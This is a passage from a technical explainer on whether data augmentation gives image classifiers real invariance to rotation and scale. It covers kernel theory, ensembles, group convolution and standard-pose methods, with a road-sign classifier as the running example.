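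The same five networks scored between 91.1% and 100% on objects turned by up to 10 degrees from their normal pose, the range in the road-sign requirement. These scores are encouraging, but they are average accuracies on a two-choice task and don't measure how often the predicted class changed.

### Models tested in 2026

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four versions of the open model Qwen. They used photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and letters from many scripts. All six models were nearly perfect at naming the object when shown an image and a rotated copy of it. They scored 100% on photographs and between 94.5% and 97.5% on sketches.

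This result is weak evidence for or against invariance, because the question also included the upright original. A model could name the object from the upright image and ignore the rotated one.

Qiu and colleagues also asked the models whether rotating the first image could produce the second. The table gives the share of real rotated copies that each model recognised.

| Images | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
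|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99.0% | 85.3% |
| Sketches | 84.8% | 73.2% |
| Printed Latin letters | 53.4% | 78.6% |
| Handwritten Latin letters | 39.1% | 37.0% |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70.2% | 55.1% |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar content and perform poorly when they have only shapes to compare. The drop from photographs to sketches and letters supports this, but the rows are not strictly comparable because the letters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees and the pictures by quarter and half turns.

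Familiarity explains the results for letters alone less well. Latin letters must be among the most familiar shapes in any training set, yet GPT-5.2 recognised rotated copies of them less often than rotated copies of characters from 50 mostly rarer scripts. It also gave more false matches on those scripts, so its overall accuracy was nearly the same on both (74.3% for printed Latin letters and 75.6% for the 50 scripts). Familiarity better explains the results for changes in size. All six models were more than 95% accurate on shrunken Latin letters, but between 74% and 83% accurate on the other scripts.

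Some of the failures may also come from how the models interpreted the question. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's recognition of rotated Malayalam characters from 34.0% to 85.1%, while its success at rejecting false matches barely changed. The same examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell from 38.3% to 34.0%.

A rotated photograph shown by itself would be a better test of invariance. *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026) tested the open model Gemma-3 this way. In one case, the model described a rotated picture of a herder with horses as a man hanging upside down over water, with ducks nearby. One example can't establish how often such errors occur.

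Two further tests from October 2026 concern a different skill, judging how an object is oriented. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open models could tell that an object had rotated with an average accuracy of 84.2%. But they were close to guessing on how far it had turned, scoring 37.1% and 39.2% on two tasks where guessing gives 33.3% and people scored 93.3% and 88.9%. In a small test with 68 appliances and appliance parts, *VISTA* (2026) found large progress between model generations, with GPT-5.4 identifying both the front and the top correctly in 92.65% of cases, compared with 55.88% for GPT-4o.

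A model can have this skill with or without invariance. A road-sign classifier could label a sign correctly at every angle without being able to estimate how far it had tilted. These results show which models are improving at spatial tasks, but they can't replace measuring the flip rate.

### What the large models trained on

A model may do well on odd poses because its invariance extends to unfamiliar images, or because its training set was large enough that those images were already familiar. We can't tell which without knowing what the model was trained on.

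Noisy Student's training included rotated images, so its stability when the whole image rotates is an invariance within, or close to, the range it was trained on. SWAG's augmentation had no rotations, but its 3.6 billion Instagram training photographs probably include many tilted ones. Poses that show another side of an object are harder to supply deliberately because, as Abbas and Deny point out, a team would need a very large number of photographs of objects in unusual poses or a very large library of three-dimensional models.

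Much less is known about vision-language models. Ollikka and colleagues suggest two possible reasons these models outperform image networks. The models may compare the image with each possible name before answering, as a person can, whereas an image network computes its scores without knowing the options. Or they may have trained on different data. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and neither it nor the 2026 tests show how many rotated or oddly posed objects the GPT, Gemini and Claude models trained on.

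This is a practical problem for a team building a road-sign classifier on such a model. The team can list every angle, size and colour change its own augmentation code produces, but it usually has no such list for the images the model was pretrained on.

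## Why does learned invariance stop near the training samples?

Augmentation makes a network give matching outputs for its training images and altered copies of them, but it doesn't make the network invariant to rotation in general. An argument about combining rotations shows how much weaker the learned property is, and a theory of very wide networks explains why training doesn't produce general invariance.

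### The chain argument

Suppose a road-sign network really were invariant to every rotation of up to 30 degrees, for every possible input. Rotating an upright stop sign $x$ by 30 degrees would then leave the output unchanged. But the tilted picture is itself an input, so rotating it by another 30 degrees would leave the output unchanged too. If $r$ is a rotation of 30 degrees, six steps reach a half turn:

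$$f(x) = f(rx) = f(r^2x) = \dots = f(r^6x)$$

*Learning Invariances using the Marginal Likelihood* (van der Wilk, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule that a function strictly invariant to a set of transformations is also invariant to every combination of them. If a network trained on signs rotated by up to 30 degrees were strictly invariant to those rotations, it would also handle upside-down signs, because six 30-degree rotations make 180 degrees. Strict invariance to one-degree rotations would be enough too, since 180 of them make the same turn.

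The argument still holds if each step changes the output slightly. If no step changes it by more than $e$, six steps change it by at most $6e$. For example, if a 30-degree turn never changed the probability of "stop" by more than 0.01, turning the sign upside down could change it by at most 0.06.

A large drop in accuracy outside the training range means that the invariance doesn't hold for all inputs. Li and Cheng's digit transformer, trained on rotations of up to 60 degrees, was right about 95% of the time near upright. If it is that accurate at 30 degrees on either side, its predictions at those two angles can differ on at most about 10% of digits. If every 60-degree turn changed so few predictions, three in a row would change at most about 30%. But accuracy fell by about 55 points far from upright, so some later turn must have changed far more than 10% of predictions.

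The chain should sometimes break, as when a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. If the half turn takes the probability of "6" from 1 to 0, at least one of the six steps must lower it by at least a sixth. van der Wilk and colleagues therefore distinguish strict invariance from "insensitivity", which only requires that a random transformation seldom changes the output by much. Augmentation aims for insensitivity, which is often more useful, but errors can add up along the chain.

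*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) takes the steps to their limit by measuring how fast a network's output changes under an infinitesimally small transformation. It averages this rate over the data distribution and describes the result as only a proxy for strict equivariance everywhere. The average can be low on upright photographs even if the rate is high at 45 degrees, so a low average can't support the chain of steps.

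### Where the chain breaks

The augmentation code rotates only original photographs, so training includes $x$ and $rx$ with the same label but never $r^2x$. This covers the first step, $f(rx) = f(x)$, but not the next, $f(r^2x) = f(rx)$. The chain can continue only if some original photographs were already tilted, as with the blood vessels.

A network can therefore reach zero training error without satisfying the later steps. Azulay and Weiss point out that the same is true of shifts.

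An example from van der Wilk and colleagues shows that the model that fits the training data better can be the wrong one. They generated data from a function of two numbers whose value stays the same when the numbers are swapped, and compared a model with this symmetry built in to one without it. The model without the symmetry fitted the training data slightly better, but the symmetric model was much better on new data, because each training point also gave it the value at the swapped position.

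This explains why a network may fail outside the augmented range, but not why it actually does, since it could in principle learn that angle never affects the label and apply that rule at every angle.

### Prediction by similarity

Perin and Deny explain why ordinary networks don't find the rule. Their theory starts from a result about very wide networks, which have many units in each layer. If the weights are suitably scaled, each one stays close to its random starting value throughout training. Together, these tiny changes are enough to fit the training data well, but they are small enough that the network's output depends on them almost linearly, so the result of training can be calculated exactly.

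Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, give the formula for networks trained on squared error. After long training, the average prediction over all random starting weights is

$$\bar f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = K^{-1}y$$

Here $x_i$ are the training images and $y$ is the list of their labels. The kernel $k(x, x_i)$ measures how similar two images are, and the matrix $K$ holds its value for every pair of training images. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities between $x$ and the training images, with weights $\alpha_i$ chosen so that the formula gives the right label for each one. This method is called kernel regression.

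For a neural network, two images are similar if a training step on one also changes the output for the other. The network's architecture and the distribution of its starting weights determine these similarities before training begins. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ but does not change the similarities. Training on forty kinds of sign at every angle therefore can't make an upright sign of a forty-first kind more similar to its tilted copy.

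For very wide networks, Azulay and Weiss's comparison with a support vector machine is therefore nearly exact.

### The error on a missing pose

Perin and Deny use this formula to calculate the error when training leaves out one pose of one object. Let $K$ and $y$ now cover all the images, including the missing image $i$. Let $\tilde y$ be $y$ with the prediction $\mu$ in place of the missing label $y_i$.

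1. Kernel regression gives the missing image no weight, because it wasn't in the training set. The predictions on all the images are therefore $\tilde y = K\alpha$, with $\alpha_i = 0$.
2. Multiplying by $K^{-1}$ shows that entry $i$ of $K^{-1}\tilde y$ is zero.
3. $\tilde y$ differs from $y$ only in entry $i$, by $y_i - \mu$. Entry $i$ of $K^{-1}\tilde y$ is therefore $[K^{-1}y]_i - (y_i-\mu)[K^{-1}]_{ii}$.
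4. Setting this to zero gives the error:

$$y_i - \mu = \frac{[K^{-1}y]_i}{[K^{-1}]_{ii}}$$

This holds for any set of images. It becomes simpler if there are two objects, with labels +1 and -1, whose rotated copies alternate around a circle at equal distances. Each row of $K$ is then the previous row shifted by one place, and the eigenvectors of $K$ are waves around the circle. (An eigenvector is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue.)

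The alternating labels +1, -1, +1, -1 are the wave with the highest possible frequency. If its eigenvalue is $\lambda_N$, then $K^{-1}y = y/\lambda_N$. The diagonal entries of $K^{-1}$ are all equal, so each is the average of the inverse eigenvalues. For a missing label of +1, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle \lambda^{-1}\rangle}$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all eigenvalues. The prediction is $1 - \varepsilon$, so its sign is right whenever $\varepsilon$ is below 1. Perin and Deny reach the same formula by a geometric route.

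### Four pictures on a circle

Take a stop sign (+1) and a no-entry sign (-1), each in two poses half a turn apart. The four pictures alternate around the circle, and the upright stop sign is missing from training. Its similarity is 1 to itself, $a$ to each picture of the no-entry sign, and $b$ to the upside-down stop sign, so its row of the kernel is $(1, a, b, a)$. The eigenvalues are

$$\lambda_0 = 1+2a+b, \qquad \lambda_1 = \lambda_3 = 1-b, \qquad \lambda_2 = 1-2a+b$$

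and $\lambda_2$ is the one with the highest frequency. The table compares two objects that look alike with two that don't, keeping $b$ at 0.3.

| | Similar objects, $a = 0.6$ | Different objects, $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues $\lambda_0, \lambda_1, \lambda_2, \lambda_3$ | 2.5, 0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | 1.5, 0.7, 1.1, 0.7 |
| Their inverses | 0.40, 1.43, 10, 1.43 | 0.67, 1.43, 0.91, 1.43 |
| Average inverse | 3.31 | 1.11 |
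| Error $\varepsilon$ | 3.02 | 0.82 |
| Prediction for the missing sign | -2.02 | +0.18 |

When the objects look alike, the prediction is -2.02, so the network misclassifies the stop sign as "no entry". Solving for the weights gives 4.31 for the upside-down stop sign, which contributes 0.3 × 4.31 = +1.29. The two no-entry pictures get weights of -2.76 each and together contribute 2 × 0.6 × (-2.76) = -3.31. The missing sign looks more like the no-entry pictures than like its own upside-down copy, and the formula uses no other information about it.

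When the objects look different, the prediction is +0.18, which has the right sign but is far from +1. With $b$ at 0.3, the prediction changes sign when $a$ is about 0.21. For the sign to be right, the similarity to the wrong object has to be well below the similarity to the right one, because two pictures of the wrong object are nearby and only one of the right object.

### Separated classes and closely spaced angles

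The example illustrates one of Perin and Deny's two conditions for success, that the classes must be well separated. Moving the objects farther apart lowers $a$, which raises $\lambda_2$ and shrinks the numerator of the error.

The other condition is that the copies of each object must lie close together. Suppose two pictures of the same object have similarity $0.5^{1-\cos\varphi}$ when they are an angle $\varphi$ apart on the circle, and pictures of different objects have half that. With two poses each, the kernel row is (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The error is 1.17 and the prediction is -0.17, which is wrong. With the same kernel but four poses each, the row is (1, 0.41, 0.5, 0.15, 0.25, 0.15, 0.5, 0.41). The error falls to 0.44 and the prediction becomes +0.56, which is right.

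In this example, the missing pose has closer neighbours of its own class, but the network has not learned anything about rotation. This matches the gradual improvement that Perin and Deny saw on rotated digits as they added angles.

It also suggests why invariance often fails outside a sampled range, although Perin and Deny did not study that case. An image rotated by 90 degrees has training copies of its own class on only one side, and those stop at 30 degrees, so its nearest neighbours may belong to another class. Perin and Deny point out that an upside-down 4 may look more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

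Many researchers have found that networks tend to learn simple solutions. Perin and Deny note that these studies usually count a solution as simple if it is smooth, meaning that nearby inputs get similar outputs. A picture and its upside-down copy are far apart in pixels, so a bias toward smoothness doesn't lead a network to give them the same output, even though ignoring rotation seems simple.

### When training covers the whole group

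Gerken and Kessel, however, use the same kernel theory to prove that if training includes every image under every transformation in a finite group, the average prediction is exactly invariant for every input, including images unlike any in the training set.

For a broad class of networks, rotating both images in a pair leaves their similarity unchanged, so rotating the test image forwards is equivalent to rotating the training image backwards:

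$$\bar f(gx) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(gx, x_i) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, g^{-1}x_i)$$

If training includes every rotated copy of each image, $g^{-1}x_i$ is also a training image, with the same label and weight as $x_i$. Rotating the input by $g$ therefore only reorders the terms in the sum, so the prediction doesn't change.

This argument fails when the range of angles is limited. Suppose training covers angles from -30 to +30 degrees, and someone rotates a new sign by 20 degrees. The backward rotation turns the training copies into copies from -50 to +10 degrees, and those between -50 and -30 were never in the training set. The sums can therefore differ even for a rotation inside the sampled range.

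Covering the whole group doesn't make a single network invariant either. The result applies to an ensemble, the average of many networks trained from different random starting weights. Fully trained networks all label the training images correctly, but they can disagree elsewhere, and only their average is invariant there. Consistent with this, the raw scores of the perceptrons that Moskalev and colleagues trained on all four quarter turns still changed a great deal as a digit rotated.

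*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) shows that the ensemble result also holds at finite width, with random augmentation, and for many kinds of network. It also notes that a single augmented model isn't guaranteed to obey the symmetry exactly, particularly on unfamiliar data.

### Inside the network

The kernel theory describes a network's predictions but not the layers that produce them. Measurements inside trained networks suggest a compatible mechanism, in which a network learns features for each orientation separately and combines them near the output. The evidence is that Moskalev and colleagues found low saliency similarity, and Kvinge and colleagues found that equivariance did not grow in the intermediate layers they tested.

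Such a network might have separate features for an upright bar, a bar at 15 degrees and a bar at 30 degrees, with a late layer that connects all three to the digit 7. This arrangement doesn't provide a feature for a bar at 60 degrees, or connect such a feature to the 7 if the network has one for some other reason.

Quiroga, Ronchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested which layers of a network can learn rotation invariance. They trained convolutional networks on upright MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, then retrained some layers on images rotated by any angle while keeping the others fixed. Retraining layers near the output worked best. The earlier layers, though trained only on upright images, must therefore have kept enough information about rotated ones for later layers to use.

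Retraining only the final layer worked less well. Quiroga and colleagues suggest that the layer before it had already discarded some of the information the final layer needed. The experiment shows where a network can gain invariance, but ordinary training with augmentation may produce it elsewhere in the network.

*Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019) measured each layer of a network trained with augmentation and found that its representations were no more invariant than the raw pixels. Adding a loss term that rewards invariance in each layer made every layer except the last more invariant than the pixels. Accuracy was 92.2% with the term and 91.5% without it, so the network did not have to give up invariance to be accurate.

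*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) compared ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with and without an augmentation and measured how much the augmentation changed each layer's features. Training with the augmentation made all but the first one or two layers more invariant, with the largest gains in the first block of layers and in the final layer, which averages the features over the image.

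These two results may not conflict, because one compares an augmented network with raw pixels and the other compares it with an unaugmented network. Some layers of an unaugmented network could be more sensitive than the pixels, and augmentation could reduce their sensitivity to that of the pixels. Neither result shows this directly, but the 2018 measurements rule out the claim that augmentation affects only the last layers.

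*SEIS* found that invariance rose and equivariance fell towards the deeper layers of ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. Augmentation with shifts, rotations and similar changes helped the deeper layers keep more equivariance. This is more encouraging than finding entirely separate features would be, because an equivariant layer responds to a transformation in an orderly way.

For shifts, though, such equivariance may only be invariance. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) found that random crops and RandAugment increased equivariance to shifts in the middle and later layers. But the invariance and equivariance scores did not differ, and the paper concludes that "any equivariance learned is just invariance". The features had become less sensitive to position rather than learning to move with the object.

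Subsampling makes a network's features less invariant to shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained a separate classifier on each of several layers in networks pretrained on ImageNet, then shifted the input by one pixel. The classifiers on early layers changed their predictions less than 5% of the time. Those on deeper layers did so more often, because each round of subsampling made the features depend more on the object's exact position. An augmented network may therefore combine its features for different positions near the output while subsampling makes its deeper features less stable.

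### How far the theory matches real networks

Perin and Deny tested their formula on pairs of MNIST digits from different classes, each rotated in 45-degree steps. The rotated copies of real digits don't alternate at equal distances, so Perin and Deny averaged the kernel matrix along its diagonals to give it the form the formula requires. They had no theoretical justification for the averaging, but the formula still closely tracked the error of exact kernel regression. It did so for fully connected networks with one or five hidden layers and for a convolutional network with a fully connected last layer.

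Networks of finite width also behaved much as the formula predicted. In the most realistic test, Perin and Deny used all ten digits, with 13 images of each, and compared the predicted accuracy with that of a normally trained network with two hidden layers. Both accuracies rose gradually as Perin and Deny added angles. With several images per class, the formula no longer predicted the size of the error correctly, but it still indicated which sets of digits would be harder.

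The match was weaker for a convolutional network that averages its features over the whole image. Its errors on the missing rotations were remarkably low, although nothing in its structure guarantees invariance to rotation. Perin and Deny suggest that averaging exposes local similarities between rotated copies, such as short strokes that look alike wherever they occur. The architecture could therefore make rotated copies more similar from the start, which corresponds to raising $b$ in the four-picture example.

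The theory predicts zero error when the invariance is built into the network. The same network is designed to ignore shifts, so the similarity between an image and its shifted copy is exactly 1. Setting $b$ to 1 makes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_3$ zero, so the average inverse eigenvalue becomes infinite and the predicted error falls to zero. Perin and Deny found zero error in practice too. A convolutional network with a fully connected last layer has no such guarantee, and it generalised poorly to missing shifts.

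The theory's main limitation is that it assumes a fixed kernel. In real networks, the similarities between images can change during training, and Perin and Deny cite evidence that they change quickly in the first few passes through the data, in ways that suit the task. So a network could in principle learn to treat an image and its rotated copy as similar. Perin and Deny didn't see this in their own networks on rotated digits, but they don't rule it out in other settings.

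*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026) studies kernels that do adapt to the data, using binary operations (rules that combine two elements into a third) as tasks. Training sets of the same size could lead to extremely different results, depending on the symmetries of the examples they contained, so adaptation doesn't ensure that a model generalises. The paper doesn't explain why some models struggle to learn symmetries in the way that Perin and Deny observed, but suggests that a better understanding of adaptive kernels may help.

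## When does the invariance extend, and what else can secure it?

Learned invariance extends furthest when training covers a whole group of transformations for every class. For rotation, that means the full circle, which leaves no angle outside the sampled range. But training on all rotations can reduce accuracy, and some signs change meaning when rotated. A team can also average many augmented networks, build the invariance into the network's structure, or rotate every input to a standard pose before classifying it. Unlike augmenting a single network, these methods can make the invariance hold on unfamiliar images.

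### Augmenting over the full circle

Quiroga and colleagues trained networks on images rotated by random angles between 0 and 360 degrees. On MNIST, these networks lost only one to two percentage points of accuracy on upright digits. Networks trained on upright digits alone dropped about 55 points, to near 40%, when the test digits were rotated. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar, with larger drops.

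Full-circle augmentation leaves no angles outside the range, and if the code rotates every class, no class is only partly varied. It doesn't guarantee invariance on unfamiliar images, though. Moskalev and colleagues trained their perceptrons on all four quarter turns, which form a complete group, and the invariance still weakened as the images changed from digits to clothing.

Training with rotations can also reduce accuracy on unrotated images much more than it does on MNIST. In *Training or Architecture?*, Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues (2021) found that random rotations during training lowered accuracy on unrotated CIFAR-10 photographs from 93.98% to 85.54%. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, accuracy fell from 77.41% to 69.89%. On HAM10000, a set of skin lesion photographs, it barely changed (93.82% to 93.30%). A likely reason is that birds and cars have a usual way up, which an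 unaugmented network can rely on, while skin lesions do not.

Results were uneven even at angles that training covered. The augmented CIFAR-10 network averaged 75.99% accuracy across all 360 angles, but it classified only 44.71% of the photographs correctly at every angle.

Changes in size are harder to cover than rotations, because rotations repeat after 360 degrees and the range of sizes is unlimited. Gandikota and colleagues trained PointNet, a network for point clouds, on randomly rescaled objects from ModelNet40. They tested it at nine sizes, from a thousandth to a thousand times the original.

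| Sizes in training | Original size | Average of nine sizes | Worst size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.25 | 85.96% | 24.05% | 0.00% |
| 0.01 to 100 | 82.35% | 48.60% | 0.00% |
| 0.001 to 1,000 | 30.69% | 41.14% | 2.33% |

As with the digits, training on a narrow range of sizes helped little outside that range. The widest range covered every test size, but the network trained on it did badly at nearly all of them, including the original size. Widening the range therefore helps only while the network can still fit the sampled data. The widest range was extreme, though, and a road-sign camera needs a far smaller one.

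### Harm to particular classes

Random crops can severely reduce accuracy on some classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun describe a network pretrained on ImageNet and then used on iNaturalist. Including random crops in the pretraining lowered its accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that such losses on ImageNet are partly caused by its labels. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if it shows several objects, and some of its classes mean nearly the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They trained ResNet-50 networks with random crops of different strengths, the strongest of which could keep as little as 8% of the photograph. For the 50 classes that lost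 most, average accuracy fell by 5 points under the original labels but only 1 point when any plausible label counted as correct. Counting any plausible label also reduced the number of classes that lost more than 4 points from 83 to 37.

The remaining harm came from pairs of classes that cropping made more alike. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keeps the label "car" during training, so the network tends to label photographs of wheels "car" too. Among the confusions that affected classes most, about 53% were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. 21% were between objects that often appear together, 16% between ambiguous classes, and 10% between unrelated ones, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

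Balestriero and colleagues found that switching off augmentation for the classes it harms doesn't remedy the harm. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced augmentation for the classes that the network had begun to wrongly predict more often, such as "car" in the wheel example.

| Cropping in training | All classes | 50 harmed classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| Mild for every class | 74.65% | 59.11% |
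| None for harmed classes | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Adjusted for 50 wrongly predicted classes | 76.68% | 56.34% |

Switching off cropping for the harmed classes lowered their accuracy by almost 11 points. Adjusting cropping for the classes they were confused with raised the harmed classes' accuracy by about 2.4 points and hardly changed the overall average. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) describes another method, which treats augmentation as a two-player game. The paper reports that on five datasets the method limited how much augmentation widened the gap between the most and least accurate classes.

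Arrow signs could have the same problem. If the code rotates an "ahead only" sign by a quarter turn and keeps its label, training includes a left-pointing arrow labelled "ahead only", and the network may then mistake "turn left" signs for "ahead only". Switching off rotation for "turn left" would leave the wrongly labelled arrows in place, so the team has to limit the rotation of "ahead only" and, for the same reason, of every other arrow sign.

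Applying this to rotation is an inference, because Kirichenko and colleagues saw similar confusions with colour jitter, RandAugment and mixup (which blends pairs of images) but didn't study rotation by itself.

### Averaging many networks

As explained in the previous section, full augmentation can make the average of an ensemble exactly invariant on every input. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* gives an argument for this that is easier to picture than the kernel argument and doesn't need very wide networks.

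In a suitable network, turning the input has the same effect on the output as turning the weights the other way. If $A$ stands for all the weights and $g$ for a quarter turn,

$$f_A(gx) = f_{g^{-1}A}(x)$$

for a classifier whose labels don't depend on angle. In a convolutional network, turning the weights means turning each filter.

Suppose the random starting weights are as likely to be $g^{-1}A$ as $A$. If training uses every quarter turn equally often, the loss is the same for both sets of weights, so they remain turned copies of each other throughout training. A network that gives an unfamiliar picture a score of 0.9 upright and 0.3 on its side then has an equally likely counterpart with the scores swapped. Each network is sensitive to the turn, but the average over all of them is 0.6 in both poses. The argument does not require $x$ to resemble the training images.

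The result depends on several conditions:

1. The transformations form a group, and training draws evenly from all of it. Rotations between -30 and +30 degrees don't meet this condition.
2. The group is compact, which roughly means that it has no infinite extent. Rotations qualify, but unlimited changes in size don't.
3. Turning the starting weights doesn't change how likely they are. Drawing them from a standard Gaussian distribution is enough if the next condition holds.
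4. The network's structure doesn't favour an orientation. Square filters are fine for quarter turns, but filters with an extra weight in only some corners are not.
5. The average runs over every possible random start, so in principle it needs infinitely many networks.

Gerken and Kessel's version requires stronger conditions, including infinite width, squared error and a finite group. Both guarantees also hold throughout training, even before the first step, so they don't establish whether the shared answer is correct.

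For the road-sign camera, the theorems therefore don't guarantee invariance at angles outside a limited training range, and they don't apply to a single network. They do cover unfamiliar images, as long as training included the whole group. They also cover rare classes, because even a class with five photographs meets the conditions if the code applies every rotation to each one. The partly varied classes in Zhou and colleagues' experiments don't meet the conditions, because they lacked most of the transformations.

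A team can't augment with infinitely many angles at once, but it can use a smaller group. Augmenting with quarter turns, for example, makes the average invariant to quarter turns only. For rotations in three dimensions, *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* suggests the 60 rotations that leave an icosahedron (a solid with 20 triangular faces) looking the same. Gerken and Kessel bound the remaining error for transformations in between:

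$$|\bar f(x) - \bar f(gx)| \le \epsilon\, C(x)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest distance from any member of the full group to the nearest member used in training, and $C(x)$ depends on the input but not on $g$. More closely spaced training angles tighten the bound.

They also give the number $M$ of networks that keeps the average within $\delta$ of its ideal value with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

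$$M > -\frac{2\,\Sigma(x)}{\delta^2}\ln(\sqrt{\pi}\,\varepsilon)$$

where $\Sigma(x)$ is the variance of the networks' outputs on input $x$. If the outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the variance is 0.04. To be within 0.05 of the ideal average with 99% probability takes about 130 networks. Two poses could each be off by that much in opposite directions, so their outputs could still differ by 0.10.

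### Ensembles of practical size

Gerken and Kessel trained networks on Fashion-MNIST clothing images, rotated by equal steps around the circle, and tested them on handwritten digits. No clothing class is correct for a digit, so the test measured only whether the predicted class stayed the same when the digit was rotated. Their results are converted here to flip rates, the average share of rotated copies whose predicted class differed from that of the unrotated digit.

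| Method | 4 angles | 8 angles | 16 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks with augmentation | 20% | 18% | 22% |
| Ensemble with augmentation | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| Built-in rotation | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| Learned standard pose | 0% | 8% | 24% |

The ensemble removed about three quarters of the flips. It matched the network with built-in rotation at 8 and 16 angles, where the built-in invariance was no longer exact. The ensemble had 100 networks according to the main description of the comparison but ten according to the appendix, so it is unclear how many networks this result requires. The networks in the last two rows had roughly as many weights as the whole ensemble.

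The invariance also held fairly well for rotations between the trained angles. With 16 trained angles, more than 90% of randomly chosen rotations left the ensemble's prediction unchanged.

In a simpler test, networks predicted the energy of a small grid of magnetic spins, which doesn't change when the grid is rotated by 90 degrees. On grids unlike those in training, individual networks' predictions varied across the four orientations by about 82% of a typical energy. The average predictions of large ensembles of wide networks, with up to 10,000 members, varied by about 0.8%.

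*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* tested the condition on the network's structure. It trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks, with either symmetric or lopsided filters, on digits rotated by quarter turns, then tested them on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Converted in the same way, the flip rates were about 4% for symmetric filters and 11% for lopsided ones. Violating the condition weakened the invariance without destroying it, and the paper only partly explains why the lopsided networks did so well.

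A car using an ensemble would have to run every network on every sign. One network trained to imitate the ensemble would avoid this, but the theorems would no longer apply. Flip rates of 4% to 5% are also too high for a requirement that a roll "shall not change the reported class", though they come from a much harsher test than road signs.

### Building the invariance in

The simplest built-in method applies the same network $h$ to every transformed version of the input and keeps the largest score for each class:

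$$F(x) = \max_{g \in G} h(gx)$$

If $G$ is a group, turning the input first only reorders the versions, so the maximum stays the same for any $x$ and any weights. If $G$ is only a range, the guarantee fails, for the same reason as in the kernel argument.

Running the whole network on every version of the image takes a lot of computation. Quiroga and colleagues describe group convolution, which needs less because it turns the filters instead of the image. The first layer applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter turn apart, and sometimes in mirrored versions too, using the same weights for all of them and keeping the results separate. Later layers combine the results across orientations while preserving this structure, and a final step takes the maximum over orientations.

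Suppose a filter that detects arrowheads is applied in four orientations, and its strongest responses are 5, 1, 3 and 0. Rotating the picture a quarter turn changes them to 0, 5, 1 and 3, but the maximum is still 5. The layers before the maximum are equivariant, and taking the maximum makes the result invariant.

Built-in invariance covers all three ways of going beyond the training data, provided the transformation belongs to the group. It applies to every class, however few training images it had, and to images unlike any in training. The answer may still be wrong, as with the network without subsampling.

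The guarantee is exact only under conditions that real images often break:

- **Angles between those in the group.** After a turn of 45 degrees, the arrowhead's responses might be 3, 4, 2 and 1, with a maximum of 4 instead of 5. The hue networks of Lengyel and colleagues had the same weakness.
- **Interpolation.** A quarter turn moves each pixel exactly onto another pixel. Most other rotations put pixels between grid points, and the code has to estimate new values from their neighbours. Gerken and Kessel blame this for the flips in the built-in network at 8 and 16 angles.
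- **Image borders.** A rotation of 45 degrees also changes what is in the corners of a square image.
- **Subsampling.** Number the pixels in a row from 0 to 7, and let a layer keep positions 0, 2, 4 and 6. After a half turn, those positions hold what used to be at 7, 5, 3 and 1, so the layer keeps exactly the values it previously discarded. With nine pixels the problem disappears, because positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 swap among themselves.

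A team that relies on built-in invariance therefore has to check image size, filling and subsampling, as well as which architecture it is using.

### Turning each input to a standard pose

Another method undoes the transformation before the classifier receives the image. Gandikota and colleagues use a fixed rule, called an orbit mapping, to select one image from the input's orbit, the set of all its transformed versions. An upright sign and its tilted copy have the same orbit, so the rule selects the same image for both, and any ordinary classifier then gives both the same answer.

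Dividing each point's distance from the object's centre by the average distance, for example, removes the effect of size. If an object has three points at distances 1, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the results are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the object is ten times larger, the distances are 10, 20 and 30, the average is 20, and the results are the same. PointNet with this step, trained without any size augmentation, scored 86.10% at all nine test sizes, from a thousandth to a thousand times the original. No augmented version without the step reached 50% on average.

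For rotated photographs, Gandikota and colleagues look at how brightness changes across the image.

1. Blur the image slightly to reduce noise.
2. Measure the direction in which brightness increases at 1,000 points on each of two circles around the centre.
3. Average these directions and rotate the image until the average points upwards.

Rotating the photograph rotates the average direction by the same angle, so the last step cancels the rotation. The method becomes unstable if the average is close to zero, as it would be for a perfectly symmetrical sign. The table gives results over all 360 whole-degree rotations for this method and for the worst-of-10 training that Engstrom and colleagues proposed.

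| Method | CIFAR-10, unrotated | Average angle | Worst angle | Birds, unrotated | Average angle | Worst angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 93.98% | 40.06% | 1.31% | 77.41% | 52.45% | 8.07% |
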